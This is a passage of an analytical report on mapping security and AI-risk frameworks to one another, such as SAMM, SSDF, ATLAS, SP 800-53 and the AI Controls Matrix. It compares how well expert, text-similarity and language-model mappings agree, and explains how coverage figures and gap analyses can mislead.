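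### SAMM and SSDF

One way to test inferred links is to compare them with a mapping that experts made directly. This is possible for OWASP's SAMM and NIST's Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), because people can get from one to the other through OpenCRE, and the SAMM team has also mapped the two by hand under NIST's OLIR programme.

Raichev (2024), an engineer at Codific who develops a tool for managing such frameworks, compared the two results at an OWASP conference in San Francisco to illustrate the limitations of OpenCRE's automatic mappings. Raichev concluded that good mappings still need experts. The talk's abstract does not include the number of links on which the two mappings differed, so the comparison is evidence that the problem exists but not of how large it is.

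Individual routes show what such differences look like. OWASP SAMM describes several of them:

| SAMM stream | Route through OpenCRE | SSDF entry |
|---|---|---|
| Training and awareness | Technical application security training | PO.2.2, on training |
| Threat assessment | Threat modeling processes | PW.1.1, on threat modelling |
| Architecture design | Architecture/design processes, then the related topic of threat modelling | PW.1.1 again |
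| Architecture design | Architecture/design processes, then the related topic on maintaining a secure development process | Several entries on security requirements |

The training route is an exact match, and the experts who mapped the frameworks by hand paired the same entries. The routes for architecture design are looser. Threat modelling is relevant to system design, but a team could have an excellent architecture process and no threat models. It would be wrong to treat the team's architecture score as evidence about PW.1.1, particularly since SAMM has a separate stream for threat assessment with a shorter route to the same task.

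OWASP SAMM says that Architecture design has no real direct link to an SSDF topic, and that pairing it with a range of SSDF entries would be inaccurate and unclear. The experts who mapped SAMM to SSDF manually evidently disagreed. According to OWASP SAMM's *The Application Security Challenge*, their mapping left only one SAMM stream, System Decommissioning, without an SSDF counterpart, so they must have given Architecture design one. The manual mapping is therefore not a perfect standard for judging OpenCRE's version, and where the two differ, the experts may have matched topics that are only loosely related.

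Some differences also come from the mapping rules. The manual mappers chose the closest match for each SSDF task and deliberately ignored dependencies between SAMM activities. OpenCRE's "related to" links exist partly to show such connections, so they will produce extra pairs even if every link is sound.

The direction of the mappings also complicates the comparison. The team mapped SSDF to SAMM and gave each pair a relationship type, such as "one way of achieving" or "a component of". Software then generated the reverse mapping as a plain crosswalk, according to OWASP SAMM's *SAMM Mappings* page. Raichev compared mappings from SAMM to SSDF, and in that direction the mapping made under NIST's programme has no relationship types. A comparison can therefore show which entries each version connects, but not whether the connections mean the same thing.

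### Weaknesses that ZAP cites and OpenCRE lacked

Klein Breteler's thesis contains a smaller but more detailed check. In 2022 OpenCRE's developers were adding OWASP ZAP, a tool that tests software against predefined rules. Each ZAP rule linked to a common requirement and to a weakness in MITRE's CWE list. Following both links connects the requirement to the weakness, but OpenCRE often didn't already have that weakness under that requirement.

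A script listed these cases in 36 rows covering 20 weaknesses. Three rows are identical, which leaves 34 distinct pairs of a rule and a weakness. Klein Breteler went through them by hand and found two causes, both to do with level of detail.

In some cases the rule and the weakness were both very specific. For instance, ZAP's rule for expression language injection cites a weakness with almost the same name. OpenCRE probably lacked such weaknesses because it already had a broader one that included them. Klein Breteler thought they could go under an existing broad topic, but were too narrow to serve as requirements and would add no value.

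In the other cases a specific rule cited a very broad weakness, usually because MITRE's list had nothing closer. For example, three rules cite CWE-693, Protection Mechanism Failure. They concern a missing web header, a browser security policy and isolating sites from the Spectre processor flaw. Seven rules cite CWE-642, and they range from email addresses left in a page's stored state to an outdated version of ASP.NET. If OpenCRE's editors had accepted these weaknesses automatically, users could have followed links from an outdated software version to a leaked email address. Klein Breteler advised against adding the broad entries and suggested considering one of their narrower children case by case.

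Following links thus produced 34 candidates, and a person who read them recommended neither group as it stood. This result can't be used as an error rate, because the script listed only the cases in which OpenCRE lacked the weakness and left out all those in which the three sources agreed. The links were mostly reasonable, but it was wrong to assume that a linked rule, requirement and weakness would be about equally specific. ATLAS, with its techniques and sub-techniques, would pose the same difficulty.

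### Inferred links as candidates for review

People who build these tools generally don't claim that an inferred link is proof. NIST calls derived relationships non-authoritative and describes them as a starting point for comparing documents. The 2020 version of NIST's guide, *National Cybersecurity OLIR Program*, ranked them as "Tier 2" data, below the mappings that developers submit. Raichev proposes using OpenCRE's output as a foundation for experts to review and validate.

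Keller and colleagues argue that inferred links save analysts work. Without them, they write, an analyst copies both documents into a spreadsheet, guesses from the section headings where a match might be, and reads every requirement in that section. Analysts elsewhere repeat the work and reach different answers. With the derived mapping for requirement 3.4.1, the analyst reads four CSF outcomes instead of the whole framework and can reject the two poor matches in a few minutes.

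Inferred links can also reach frameworks that a hub doesn't include. Raichev suggests combining manual mappings with OpenCRE to do this. The SAMM team has mapped BSIMM, another model of secure development, directly to SAMM. A BSIMM user could therefore go from BSIMM to SAMM, then to a common requirement, and then to ISO/IEC 27001, which adds one more link to the chain.

OWASP SAMM argues that a hub is especially helpful when a mapping isn't exact, because the related topics show readers how much there is to consider. That is a fair point for readers who want guidance. A developer who follows the route from architecture design to threat modelling will find something worth reading, whatever the formal relationship between the two. But the related topics don't help an auditor, who needs to know whether work on one entry counts towards the other.

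Following links through the hub saves searching, but someone still has to read the entries at both ends to judge whether they match. A reviewer will notice a bad candidate, but a good match that no chain of links reaches never appears on the list. If the right CSF outcome for a requirement has no link to the control in the middle, an analyst who reads only the candidates will conclude that there is no match. Anyone who intends to report a gap therefore has to search beyond the list.

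For the 300 pairs among 25 frameworks, a hub therefore yields only lists of candidate matches, and an expert needs to review each pair that somebody relies on. Most of the pairs will never matter to anyone. The company with the email assistant needs perhaps three, which is few enough for someone to read carefully.

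## How experts, text similarity and language models produce mappings, and how far they agree

Even careful readers can disagree about whether two entries match. Links in a mapping come from experts who compare the entries, software that measures how similar the texts are, or a language model that judges whether they match. Researchers have begun to measure how far these methods agree, mostly on ATT&CK and general security frameworks rather than on documents about AI.

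### Expert comparison

In the most careful version of expert comparison, two people independently judge every pair. They then discuss any differences or have a third person settle them, which is called adjudication.

The percentage of pairs on which two people agree can be misleading, because most pairs in any mapping are unrelated. Suppose two people each link 10% of the pairs at random. They will agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement. If the two actually agree on 94% of pairs, kappa is (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.67. A kappa of 0 means they agree no more often than expected by chance, and 1 means they always agree. Krippendorff's alpha uses the same scale and works for more than two raters.

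Many mappings have no figure for agreement between people because one person made all the judgements or a second person only reviewed what the first had written.

### Text similarity

Software can compare far more pairs than people can read. It turns each entry into an embedding, the list of numbers that OpenCRE's chatbot also uses, and calculates the cosine similarity of two lists A and B:

cosine similarity = (A · B) / (|A| × |B|)

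A · B is what you get by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results. |A| is the length of A, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. A result of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles.

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the software assigns the vector (2, 1, 2) to AML.T0051.001 (indirect prompt injection), (1, 2, 2) to SI-10 (input validation) and (2, −2, 1) to AC-6 (least privilege). Each vector has length 3, because the squares of its numbers add up to 9.

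| Pair | A · B | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| AML.T0051.001 and SI-10 | 2×1 + 1×2 + 2×2 = 8 | 8/9, about 0.89 |
| AML.T0051.001 and AC-6 | 2×2 + 1×(−2) + 2×1 = 4 | 4/9, about 0.44 |

The mapper then chooses a threshold and links every pair that scores above it. *AppSec Core* (Farinha, 2026) used a threshold of about 0.41, which would link both pairs. *AegisShield* (2025) compares threat models written by software with ones written by experts and uses a threshold of 0.7, which would link only SI-10. Neither threshold is right in general because different embedding models produce different ranges of scores, so a mapper has to set the threshold using pairs that people have already judged.

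The example's numbers are invented, but they illustrate a real weakness. Cosine similarity measures whether two texts are about similar things, not whether a control would hinder an attack. SI-10 would probably score well because its text, like the description of the attack, is about input, but AC-6 could do more to limit the damage from the hijacked email assistant.

Farinha's results suggest that this matters in practice. AppSec Core describes the security work of software engineers as a set of objectives, practices and other elements. Farinha compared these with 31 outside sources, and text similarity produced 18,673 links. Farinha also mapped 26 of the sources with hand-written rules and reviewed the results. In a spot check of 30 links from each set, Farinha judged that 63% of the similarity links to objectives were wrong, compared with 17% of the reviewed ones. The difference is large,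 although the samples are small and Farinha both made and checked the reviewed links.

Farinha also withdrew much higher figures from earlier papers, which had reported that the similarity links agreed with published references for 100% of items in one comparison and 97.46% in another. The test counted two items as agreeing if any link from one fell in the same broad domain as any link from the other. There are only ten domains, and each item's links covered about half of them, so almost any two items would pass. When Farinha shuffled the pairs at random, the scores were 98.2% and 97.3%.

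A pair passes a stricter test only if both items have the same objective as their closest match. The similarity links passed for 19.7% of 142 pairs taken from the references in NIST's SSDF. On a comparable test with 138 pairs, the reviewed links passed for 42.8%, compared with 8.7% when the pairs were shuffled. Farinha had used an earlier run of that test to correct some of the reviewed links, so the test isn't fully independent. Anyone who publishes an agreement figure should also run the test on shuffled pairs, which takes a few lines of code.

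### Language models

A language model can read the descriptions of a control and an attack and infer how the control would affect the attack. Mappers commonly ask the model a yes-or-no question about each pair, which covers every pair but takes thousands of questions. Another common method is to give the model one entry and ask it to name the matches in the other framework. This takes far fewer questions, but the model may leave matches out.

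In *Mapping CVEs to MITRE ATT&CK Techniques*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) tested the second approach on published software vulnerabilities. MITRE's analysts had already mapped 1,207 of these to ATT&CK techniques by hand, and Bonhomme and Dulaunoy set aside 121 for testing. Their best model, a 122-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5, found 36% of the techniques the analysts had chosen, and 43% of the techniques it named were on the analysts' lists.

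On a first sample of only 30 vulnerabilities, the same model had scored 51% and 43%, which made it look considerably better than it was.

Bonhomme and Dulaunoy then added 984 vulnerabilities labelled by the model to the training data for a smaller, specialised classifier. The classifier's rankings didn't improve, and it got worse at recognising rare techniques. Adding more of the analysts' labels kept helping. So at the model's level of accuracy, a large number of its labels couldn't replace a smaller number from analysts.

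### Four strategies for one mapping

In *Your ATs to Ts*, Hamer, Bowen and colleagues (2025) used several methods to produce a single mapping from ATT&CK techniques to the development tasks that reduce the risk from each. They were especially interested in attacks on the software supply chain, where an attacker tampers with a component that many other products use. The tasks come from P-SSCRM, a framework that merges ten others into 73 tasks, such as updating dependencies. Nobody had previously mapped ATT&CK directly to P-SSCRM.

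The 203 techniques and 73 tasks form 14,819 possible pairs. Hamer and colleagues report 17,228 because they count a technique once under each tactic it belongs to. They searched these pairs with four separate strategies. The counts below come from *Closing the Chain* (2025), the study for which they built the mapping.

| Strategy | How it produces a link | Candidate links |
|---|---|---|
| Transitive paths | Software follows published mappings from ATT&CK through other frameworks to P-SSCRM | 2,534 |
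| Language model | A model answers whether a given task mitigates a given technique | 2,259 |
| ATT&CK mitigations | A researcher matches ATT&CK's own mitigations to tasks, and a second researcher reviews the matches | 548 |
| Incident reports | Researchers read 106 reports on the SolarWinds, Log4j and XZ Utils incidents and record what people did or recommended | 296 |

For the transitive strategy, the team collected 183 published mappings between frameworks and used a program to search them for routes. After the team discarded longer versions of the same route, 125 remained, but only 17 had usable data from end to end. One of these runs from the technique Unsecured Credentials to the SP 800-53 control SA-15, then to an SSDF task on tools, and then to the P-SSCRM task on automated security scanning.

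For the language model strategy, the team first tried GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 150 pairs, with and without a worked example in the prompt. Two researchers judged the same pairs independently and then settled their differences. The team chose GPT-4o-mini without an example because it matched the settled answers on 82% of pairs, at 3% of the cost of the other models. But the two random raters in the earlier example would also agree on 82% of pairs, so the figure means little without knowing what share of the 150 pairs the researchers had linked. Across the whole task, the model linked about 15% of pairs.

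The four strategies mostly found different links. Including some tasks that the team added later, they produced 5,766 candidates, 4,458 of them distinct, so an average of about 1.3 strategies found each distinct link. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.1, which means agreement was barely better than chance. Part of the reason is that the strategies relied on different evidence. An incident report can support a link only for an attack that somebody has written about, and a transitive path exists only where other people have published mappings.

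Because agreement was low, Hamer and colleagues combined the four strategies and accepted a link only if at least three had produced it. This gave 235 links. Another 16 links go to the added tasks, for which only three strategies were available and two had to agree. The resulting 251 links cover 94 of the 203 techniques. The rule is strict enough to exclude the path from Unsecured Credentials to automated scanning, which they use to explain the transitive strategy.

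A vote like this is most convincing when the strategies make unrelated mistakes, and these strategies probably share some. If the transitive paths went through the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's mapping to SP 800-53, they relied on ATT&CK's mitigations, as the third strategy did. GPT-4o-mini's training data may also have included the published mappings. The three votes could then amount to only one independent judgment.

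In August 2026 the team extended the mapping by hand. It selected 437 of the rejected candidates, covering 42 techniques that attackers had used in the three incidents but that had no accepted link. Two researchers independently judged each candidate using the full descriptions of the techniques and tasks, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.85. After a third researcher helped settle 26 disagreements, the team accepted 79 links.

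The three-vote rule had therefore missed at least 79 links that the researchers considered correct. But they rejected more than four-fifths of the 437, so lowering the threshold to two votes would probably have added many more bad links than good ones. The kappa shows that two people from the same team, using the same definitions, agreed on nearly every pair, so the low alpha doesn't mean the question has no answer. Experts from different organisations might agree less often.

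### Tasks that no framework had

While reading the incident reports, the researchers sometimes came across a sensible measure that matched no P-SSCRM task. Six of them met to decide which of these were real gaps, checked the ten underlying frameworks, and consulted the people who maintain P-SSCRM, who agreed. Three tasks were missing altogether:

- supporting the open-source projects that a product depends on, for example with money or paid staff
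- running automated scanning tools in the development, build, test and deployment environments
- arranging partnerships with other organisations for responding to vulnerabilities

An existing task on updating dependencies was also too narrow because it left out releasing updates in stages. Staged releases had limited the damage from the XZ Utils backdoor in some Linux distributions.

Of the four strategies, only reading reports could have found these gaps. The transitive paths end at tasks that some framework already contains, and the team asked the language model only about tasks on the list. A mapping from ATLAS to SP 800-53 would have the same limit. A program that pairs the two documents, however good, won't detect that both lack a control for the model itself.

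### Checking what a model proposes

The supply-chain study used three models, all from 2024, and the August 2026 extension relied on people rather than a newer model. Other teams have since tried newer models on related tasks, usually with some check on the output.

One option is to use fixed rules to decide which of a language model's proposed mappings to accept. *AspisAI* (Tsafac Nkombong, Dag and colleagues, 2026) lets a language model propose relationships among 26 requirements from ISO/IEC 27001, CSF 2.0, the UK's Cyber Essentials scheme and the EU's data protection law. A program accepts a proposal only if both identifiers exist, the relationship type is allowed, and the link is consistent with NIST's published references. It flags all other proposals as probably invented by the model. The program always produces the same result for the same proposal, so an auditor can reproduce its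 decisions.

Tsafac Nkombong and colleagues haven't yet measured how well a language model does, and they don't name one. The 57.1% agreement they report with NIST's references (four of seven links) is for links they made by hand. The other three links pointed to different controls in the same family, which they don't count as errors. A validator that required exact agreement would have rejected all three. The identifier check is clearly worth having, since it catches invented entries with almost no effort. The check against NIST's references is more of a trade-off, because it can't distinguish a correct link that NIST never published from a mistake.

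*When to Trust the Map* (Heo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that maps vulnerabilities in cars to a catalogue of automotive attack techniques. GPT-5.2 proposes links in repeated runs, and a separate call to the same model checks each proposal against evidence in the vulnerability's description. A small statistical model then uses the consistency of the runs and the check's result to estimate the probability that the link is correct. The system automatically confirms links above a high threshold and puts those below a low threshold on hold, and an analyst reviews the links in between.

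The test covered 58 vulnerabilities, for which four experts had chosen 98 links. With the most cautious setting, the 185 proposals divided as follows.

| Route | Proposals | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed automatically | 49 | 43 | 88% |
| Sent to an analyst | 129 | 30 | 23% |
| Put on hold | 7 | 0 | 0% |

The system separates good proposals from bad ones fairly well. But an analyst still has to read 129 proposals to find 30 good ones, so it saves less work than readers might expect from the 88%. The proposals missed the other 25 links the experts had made. In 14 of those cases, the model identified the attacker's aim but chose the wrong technique, often because the description alone didn't distinguish between similar ones. The experts could also consult outside reports that the model didn't have.

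GPT-5.2 is much stronger than the models in the supply-chain study, and stronger models have appeared since. Heo and colleagues' results show what GPT-5.2 could do with short descriptions. A newer model might well do better, but it would still need testing on the framework pair in question.

### Mappings of AI documents

Few studies apply these methods to ATLAS, the OWASP lists or NIST's AI documents. The earlier work that Radaideh and Khreis (2026) review in *SMSI* mostly links vulnerabilities or threat reports to ATT&CK, where there are expert labels to learn from.

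Farinha's study is the most direct exception. It uses text similarity to compare AppSec Core with ATLAS, OWASP's LLM and machine learning lists, NIST AI 100-2 and the AI RMF. Of 404 items, 66.1% had at least one link above the similarity threshold, short of Farinha's preset target of 70%. Several language models reviewed the other 137 items, and Farinha corrected the result and concluded that they could all fit within existing elements of AppSec Core. Most of the similarity links in the spot check were wrong, so the 66.1% is a poor guide to how many AI items really have a counterpart.

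*AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) describes an IBM project that stores mappings between AI risk lists in a standard file format. For example, it relates IBM's entry on hallucination to "Overreliance" in an older OWASP list and to "Confabulation" in NIST's AI guidance. These two aren't quite the same, since a model can confabulate without anyone relying on the answer. In *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, Dhiman (2026) compares the AI RMF with ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU's AI Act by reading the documents, and argues that tables pairing individual controls hide differences in legal status and in what each document means by risk.

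*SoK* (2026), a survey of prompt injection, maps ATLAS techniques to its own taxonomy and explains why many fall outside it. For example, it excludes AI Agent Tool Poisoning because that technique concerns how an attack is delivered.

Farinha, Bagehorn and colleagues, and Dhiman do not report any measure of agreement between independent experts. There is therefore hardly any evidence about whether a second expert would have drawn the same links in the mappings that an AI security team would most like to use.

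### What to score a mapping against

To measure a method's accuracy, researchers need a set of correct answers, or ground truth, and they often use a published mapping. A student project by Radaideh and Khreis at the University of Ottawa ranks SP 800-53 controls for each ATT&CK technique. They tested the method on 94 techniques, scoring its rankings against the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's mapping.

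The best of Radaideh and Khreis's text similarity models, SecureBERT, put a correct control first for 45% of techniques and had at least one in the top ten for 80%. Its mean reciprocal rank was 0.582. This measure gives a technique 1 point if the first correct control is at the top of the list, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if it is third, and so on, and averages the points across techniques. MiniLM, the general-purpose model that Farinha used, scored 0.124, although it did better than SecureBERT at matching vulnerabilities to techniques. Radaideh and Khreis also tested a language model, Gemma-4 26B, but only on vulnerabilities, so their study doesn't show how well a language model would choose controls.

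One correct control in ten is a fairly low standard, since many techniques have several. A bigger problem is that the scoring treats the Center's mapping as the answer key, although the Center deliberately left out nine families of SP 800-53. If a system suggests AU-6, reviewing audit records, for a technique that steals credentials, an engineer might find the suggestion helpful, but the scoring would count it as an error because AU-6 is in one of those families. A system that never suggested controls from those families would score better, so a high score can reflect either good suggestions or the same omissions as the Center's mapping.

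Expert labels made specially for a test avoid inherited omissions, but disagreements between the experts have to be handled. Heo and colleagues had their experts discuss each disagreement, and excluded vulnerabilities that didn't fit the catalogue or on which the experts reached no consensus. This gives a clean test set but removes some of the hardest cases. A system in daily use would still have to handle such cases, so its accuracy is likely to be lower than in the test.

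For *Closing the Chain*, the researchers discussed their readings of incident reports until they agreed. They deliberately didn't calculate an agreement score, because disagreements helped them find unclear points. This is a good way to improve a mapping, but readers of the finished table can't see which rows the team argued about.

When two experts disagree about a mapping, often neither is wrong. One might link AML.T0051 to SI-10 because input checks can catch some malicious emails, and another might refuse because they miss most of them. The first is judging whether the control helps at all and the second whether it helps enough, so a clearer statement of the mapping's purpose would settle it. If experts still disagree after that, keeping both answers is more honest than forcing a single one. A method shouldn't be penalized for matching only one of the experts on such a pair, and no method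 can be expected to agree with the experts more often than they agree with each other.

Checking the links in a mapping only shows which of them are wrong, so finding missing links requires a different test. Checking random unlinked pairs is slow because nearly all of them really are unrelated. A small team would do better to pick four or five techniques that matter to its product and have two people independently review SAFE-AI's 100 controls for each. The reading would take a few days and give the team its own estimate of what a mapping omits for those techniques.

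## Using mappings for gap analysis and compliance

Most organisations that use a mapping already have safeguards. They want to know how much of an unfamiliar framework these cover, usually because a customer, an auditor or a new law requires it.

### Reusing evidence

Suppose a bank has to comply with ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security; PCI DSS, the payment-card standard; and DORA, the EU's regulation on digital resilience in finance. Every quarter it reviews who has an account on its systems and keeps the signed results as evidence for AC-2, Account Management, in SP 800-53. Lethaby's *Framework Mappings and Coverage Analysis for 21 Compliance Frameworks* links AC-2 to one clause of ISO/IEC 27001, six requirements of PCI DSS and one paragraph of DORA. The bank can therefore collect the evidence once and cite it in all three audits.

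Lethaby writes that AC-2 "simultaneously satisfies" these entries, but a mapping can't show that. Each auditor still has to check that the review covered the right systems during the right period. Reusing a review also repeats its mistakes: if the bank had bought the email assistant and the bank's reviewers had forgotten the account it runs under, all three audits would contain the same omission.

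Lethaby estimates that reuse cuts evidence preparation from weeks to days, and a lookup from half a day to five minutes. These are a publisher's own claims, unsupported by measurements, and there seems to be no independent study of the savings. The five minutes cover only finding the links. Somebody still has to read the clauses, and about one in six of the links reviewed in Farinha's spot check was wrong. A proper study would count the hours spent reading and the hours lost when an auditor rejects reused evidence.

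### A gap analysis step by step

The company with the email assistant has recorded its safeguards under SP 800-53. A new customer asks it to meet the AI Controls Matrix (AICM), a catalogue from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The current version has 247 controls in 18 domains (Bregkou, 2026, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*). One domain, Model Security, has 13 controls for protecting the model itself.

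The company could work through the request like this:

1. Fix the scope: the product, the release of each framework, and the company's role. The Alliance gives separate guidance to model providers, application providers and three other roles. This company rents its model, so it is an application provider.
2. List every AICM control, including those with no counterpart in the mapping, and give a reason for each one that doesn't apply.
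3. Follow the mapping from each remaining control to SP 800-53.
4. Check that the company runs the SP 800-53 control on this product, and find the evidence.
5. Read both texts and write down what the SP 800-53 control leaves out.
6. Search by hand wherever the mapping is blank, since a blank may mean that nobody looked.
7. Give each gap an owner, who adds a safeguard, asks the supplier for one or accepts the risk.

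The table shows four rows of the result. The AICM entries are real, but the SP 800-53 pairings are illustrative, and another analyst might choose different ones.

| AICM control | Nearest SP 800-53 control | What the company has | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIS-15, on prompt injection | SI-10, Information Input Validation | A filter for malformed messages | A defence against instructions in ordinary prose |
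| SEF-04, on testing the response to AI incidents | IR-3, Incident Response Testing | A yearly ransomware exercise | An exercise in which the assistant is hijacked |
| STA-09, on a bill of materials for the service | CM-8, System Component Inventory | A list of servers and software | The model and its version |
| MDS-13, on storing models in safe file formats | SI-7, Software, Firmware, and Information Integrity | Nothing, because the provider stores the model | A written answer from the provider |

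All four rows have a counterpart in SP 800-53, so a tool that only counted links would report no gaps. The gaps appear in steps 4 and 5, when somebody compares the texts with what the company does.

Schellman, an audit firm, describes a similar procedure for companies that want to use the AICM to prepare for ISO/IEC 42001 certification. The companies check which AICM controls they already have, note the gaps, and use the Alliance's mapping to the ISO standard. A company that only wants the ISO certificate should then identify which gaps matter for certification, because the AICM includes controls that ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't require.

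### Comparing suppliers

The AICM comes with a questionnaire of 320 questions that buyers can put to every supplier to compare their answers. At Level 1 of the Alliance's scheme for AI, suppliers publish their own answers in its STAR registry, so an entry is only the supplier's description of itself. At Level 2, an outside auditor certifies them.

The Coalition for Secure AI warns that standard supplier questionnaires miss risks specific to AI. It suggests asking suppliers how they manage versions of open-source models, what they do when a model produces harmful output, and whether they can provide documentation of the model's limitations.

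Even a good questionnaire can make two different products look alike. Two suppliers of email assistants could both truthfully answer that they limit what the assistant may do, even though only one makes the user confirm each outgoing message after the assistant has read outside mail. A buyer who cares about this attack should also ask how often it succeeded in the supplier's tests.

### Catalogues that serve as hubs

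The Alliance maps the AICM to several other frameworks, so the AICM's controls can serve as a hub. The mappers grade how much of an AICM control is missing from the other framework instead of giving each link a set-theory type, and Bregkou gives the totals.

| Framework | No gap | Partial gap | Full gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIC4, Germany's criteria for AI cloud services | 210 (85%) | 34 (14%) | 3 (1%) |
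| ISO/IEC 42001 | 145 (59%) | 97 (39%) | 5 (2%) |
| AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents | 70 (28%) | 73 (30%) | 104 (42%) |
| EU AI Act | 50 (20%) | 112 (45%) | 85 (34%) |
| NIST AI RMF and its generative AI profile | 18 (7%) | 119 (48%) | 110 (45%) |

Every row adds up to 247, the number of AICM controls, so the percentages measure how much of the AICM each framework contains. The AI Act contains 20% of the AICM, but a company that has adopted the whole AICM may have met much more or less than 20% of the Act. To find out how much it has met, it would need to know what share of the Act's requirements the AICM contains.

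Bregkou reads the German figure in the right direction, concluding that a company certified against AIC4 has little left to do for the AICM. But Bregkou also cites the 59% for ISO/IEC 42001 as a reason to use the AICM when preparing for ISO certification. The AICM may well help with that, but the figure doesn't show that it does.

For some pairs of frameworks, the totals are enough to calculate a minimum overlap. AIC4 fully contains 210 of the 247 AICM controls and ISO/IEC 42001 fully contains 145, so they must share at least 210 + 145 − 247 = 108. The totals don't show whether ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act share any controls, because 145 and 50 add up to less than 247. A reader would have to compare the rows in the spreadsheet to find out.

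A full gap can also be deliberate. The publisher of AIUC-1 leaves general IT security to other standards, which accounts for 97 of its 104 full gaps. Of the remaining 150 controls, AIUC-1 fully contains 70, or 47%, and only seven are full gaps. Those seven barely change the percentage, but they matter more than the 97 to the company with the email assistant. One of them is AIS-15, on prompt injection, so the company couldn't rely on an AIUC-1 certificate to show that it has that control.

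The Secure Controls Framework also uses its own controls as the hub for mapping at least 262 laws, regulations and frameworks. Since release 2024.1, its mappers have assigned set-theory relationships, which are more informative than three grades. The AICM's "partial gap", for example, could mean that the other framework contains only part of the control, or that each has something the other lacks.

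A precise relationship type doesn't help much if the control is vague. In Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) NIST Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) version 2.0* (2026), the CSF's entire Govern function is a "subset of" one control, GOV-01, with a strength of 10, which NIST's scale reserves for equal entries. In the 2025 wording of the Secure Controls Framework, GOV-01 requires only mechanisms that help an organisation implement governance controls. The Govern function covers matters as different as staff responsibilities and supplier risks. GOV-01 is general enough to include them all, but an organisation that satisfies it may have done very little about them.

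OpenCRE's common requirements are topics, so a company can't implement them or pass an audit against them. It can instead adopt the AICM or the Secure Controls Framework as its own safeguards, and their controls give mappers specific requirements to compare with each new framework. However, a requirement that no existing control covers can't be mapped until the catalogue's publisher writes a new one. For example, the Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) NIST SP 800-160 Volume 2, Revision 1* (2026) lists "No applicable SCF control" beside AC-2(6), an enhancement of account management.

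People can combine the two kinds of hub. In September 2023, the Cloud Security Alliance linked OpenCRE to the Cloud Controls Matrix, its older catalogue for cloud services, which then had 197 controls in 17 domains. A developer can use that link to get from LOG-09 to testing guides. The AICM contains all of version 4.1 of the cloud catalogue, so an AICM user could do the same for many of its general controls after checking that the identifiers still match. The Model Security controls are new in the AICM, so the 2023 link doesn't cover them.

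### Calculating coverage

Coverage is the share of one framework's entries that have a mapped counterpart in another. It depends heavily on which links count. Suppose a company maps a customer's framework of 20 requirements to its own catalogue. Six requirements have a counterpart that equals or contains them, 8 have one that only overlaps, and 6 have none. Coverage is 30% if overlaps are excluded and 70% if they are included.

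| Rule | Calculation | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Any link counts | (6 + 8) / 20 | 70% |
| An overlap counts as half | (6 + 4) / 20 | 50% |
| Only equal or containing counterparts count | 6 / 20 | 30% |

Both figures are correct, but a salesperson will prefer the 70% and a cautious auditor the 30%. Anyone who publishes a coverage figure should therefore state the rule used to calculate it.

Lethaby uses a more detailed version of the middle rule, in which an expert estimates the percentage of each clause that is covered. The estimates for SP 800-53's coverage of NIS2, the EU's directive on the cybersecurity of important services, average 78%. Lethaby says these percentages are judgements, and publishes a reason and a statement of the gap with each one. The gap statements are more useful than the average because they show where SP 800-53 falls short, which includes notifications about suppliers,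 coordinated vulnerability disclosure and management accountability. A company subject to NIS2 has to deal with all three.

A coverage percentage also depends on the choice of denominator. KYE Protocol's *CSA AI Controls Matrix (AICM)*, a vendor's page about its own product, is headlined "79% covered". The vendor counts 11 of 14 requirements that it lists itself. The AICM had 243 controls at the time, and 11 would be less than 5% of them. The vendor gives both totals and explains that its product covers only controls that operate while an AI system is acting, but a buyer who saw only the headline would be misled.

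None of these figures measures protection, partly because they describe two documents rather than a company. If the company in the example has implemented the counterparts of only 4 of the 6 fully covered requirements, its own strict figure is 20%. Coverage also gives every requirement the same weight. One of the 6 requirements without a counterpart could be the one about untrusted email, while the other 19 concern weaknesses that no attacker has ever exploited in this product. A control can also be in place and still fail to stop the attack, as AC-6 did when the assistant forwarded the contract.

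A coverage figure can rise while security stays the same. If a mapper reclassifies 4 of the 8 overlaps as containing relationships, strict coverage goes from 30% to 50%.

### Gaps in the frameworks themselves

A gap analysis measures a company against a framework, so it can't reveal that a safeguard is missing if the framework omits it too. In its July 2025 review, the Coalition for Secure AI looked for safeguards missing from the frameworks themselves.

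| Framework | Main gap, according to the Coalition |
|---|---|
| NIST AI RMF | Helps organisations identify risks but gives few specifics on reducing them, and assumes occasional software releases when models may change continuously |
| ATLAS | Describes attacks well but lacks the countermeasures defenders need |
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | Leaves out AI other than language models and fits poorly with company-wide risk management |
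| Zero Trust Maturity Model, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA | Excludes recommendations on integrating AI |
| Generative AI Security Scoping Matrix, from Amazon's cloud business | Helps divide responsibilities but gives little practical detail |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Lists over 1,000 risks with minimal guidance on reducing them |

The review reflects the judgement of practitioners, mostly from large technology companies, and has no data on how often these gaps cause problems. Its criticism of ATLAS seems too strong, since ATLAS includes mitigations and SAFE-AI had been published three months earlier. However, an engineer still needs much more detail to implement a mitigation.

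The Coalition is more persuasive about the problems it finds in all the frameworks, which it traces to their origins in traditional software security. Besides mixing data and instructions, AI systems have some weaknesses that appear only when people interact with them. The same model can also give different outputs to the same input, so it may pass a test once and fail it later. If two frameworks neglect these problems, a mapping between them could show 100% coverage even though the company would still be exposed.

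The Coalition also complains that security teams spend time reconciling terms when they could be building defences. It wants the frameworks to converge on a single threat taxonomy and common testing methods.

### What a mapping proves to an auditor or regulator

An auditor can use a mapping to decide which records to ask for, but not as proof that a safeguard exists or works.

The law may determine which documents count with a regulator. The EU AI Act's requirements for providers of high-risk AI systems include cybersecurity. A system that screens job applicants, one of NIST's two examples of predictive AI, is high-risk, but the email assistant probably isn't.

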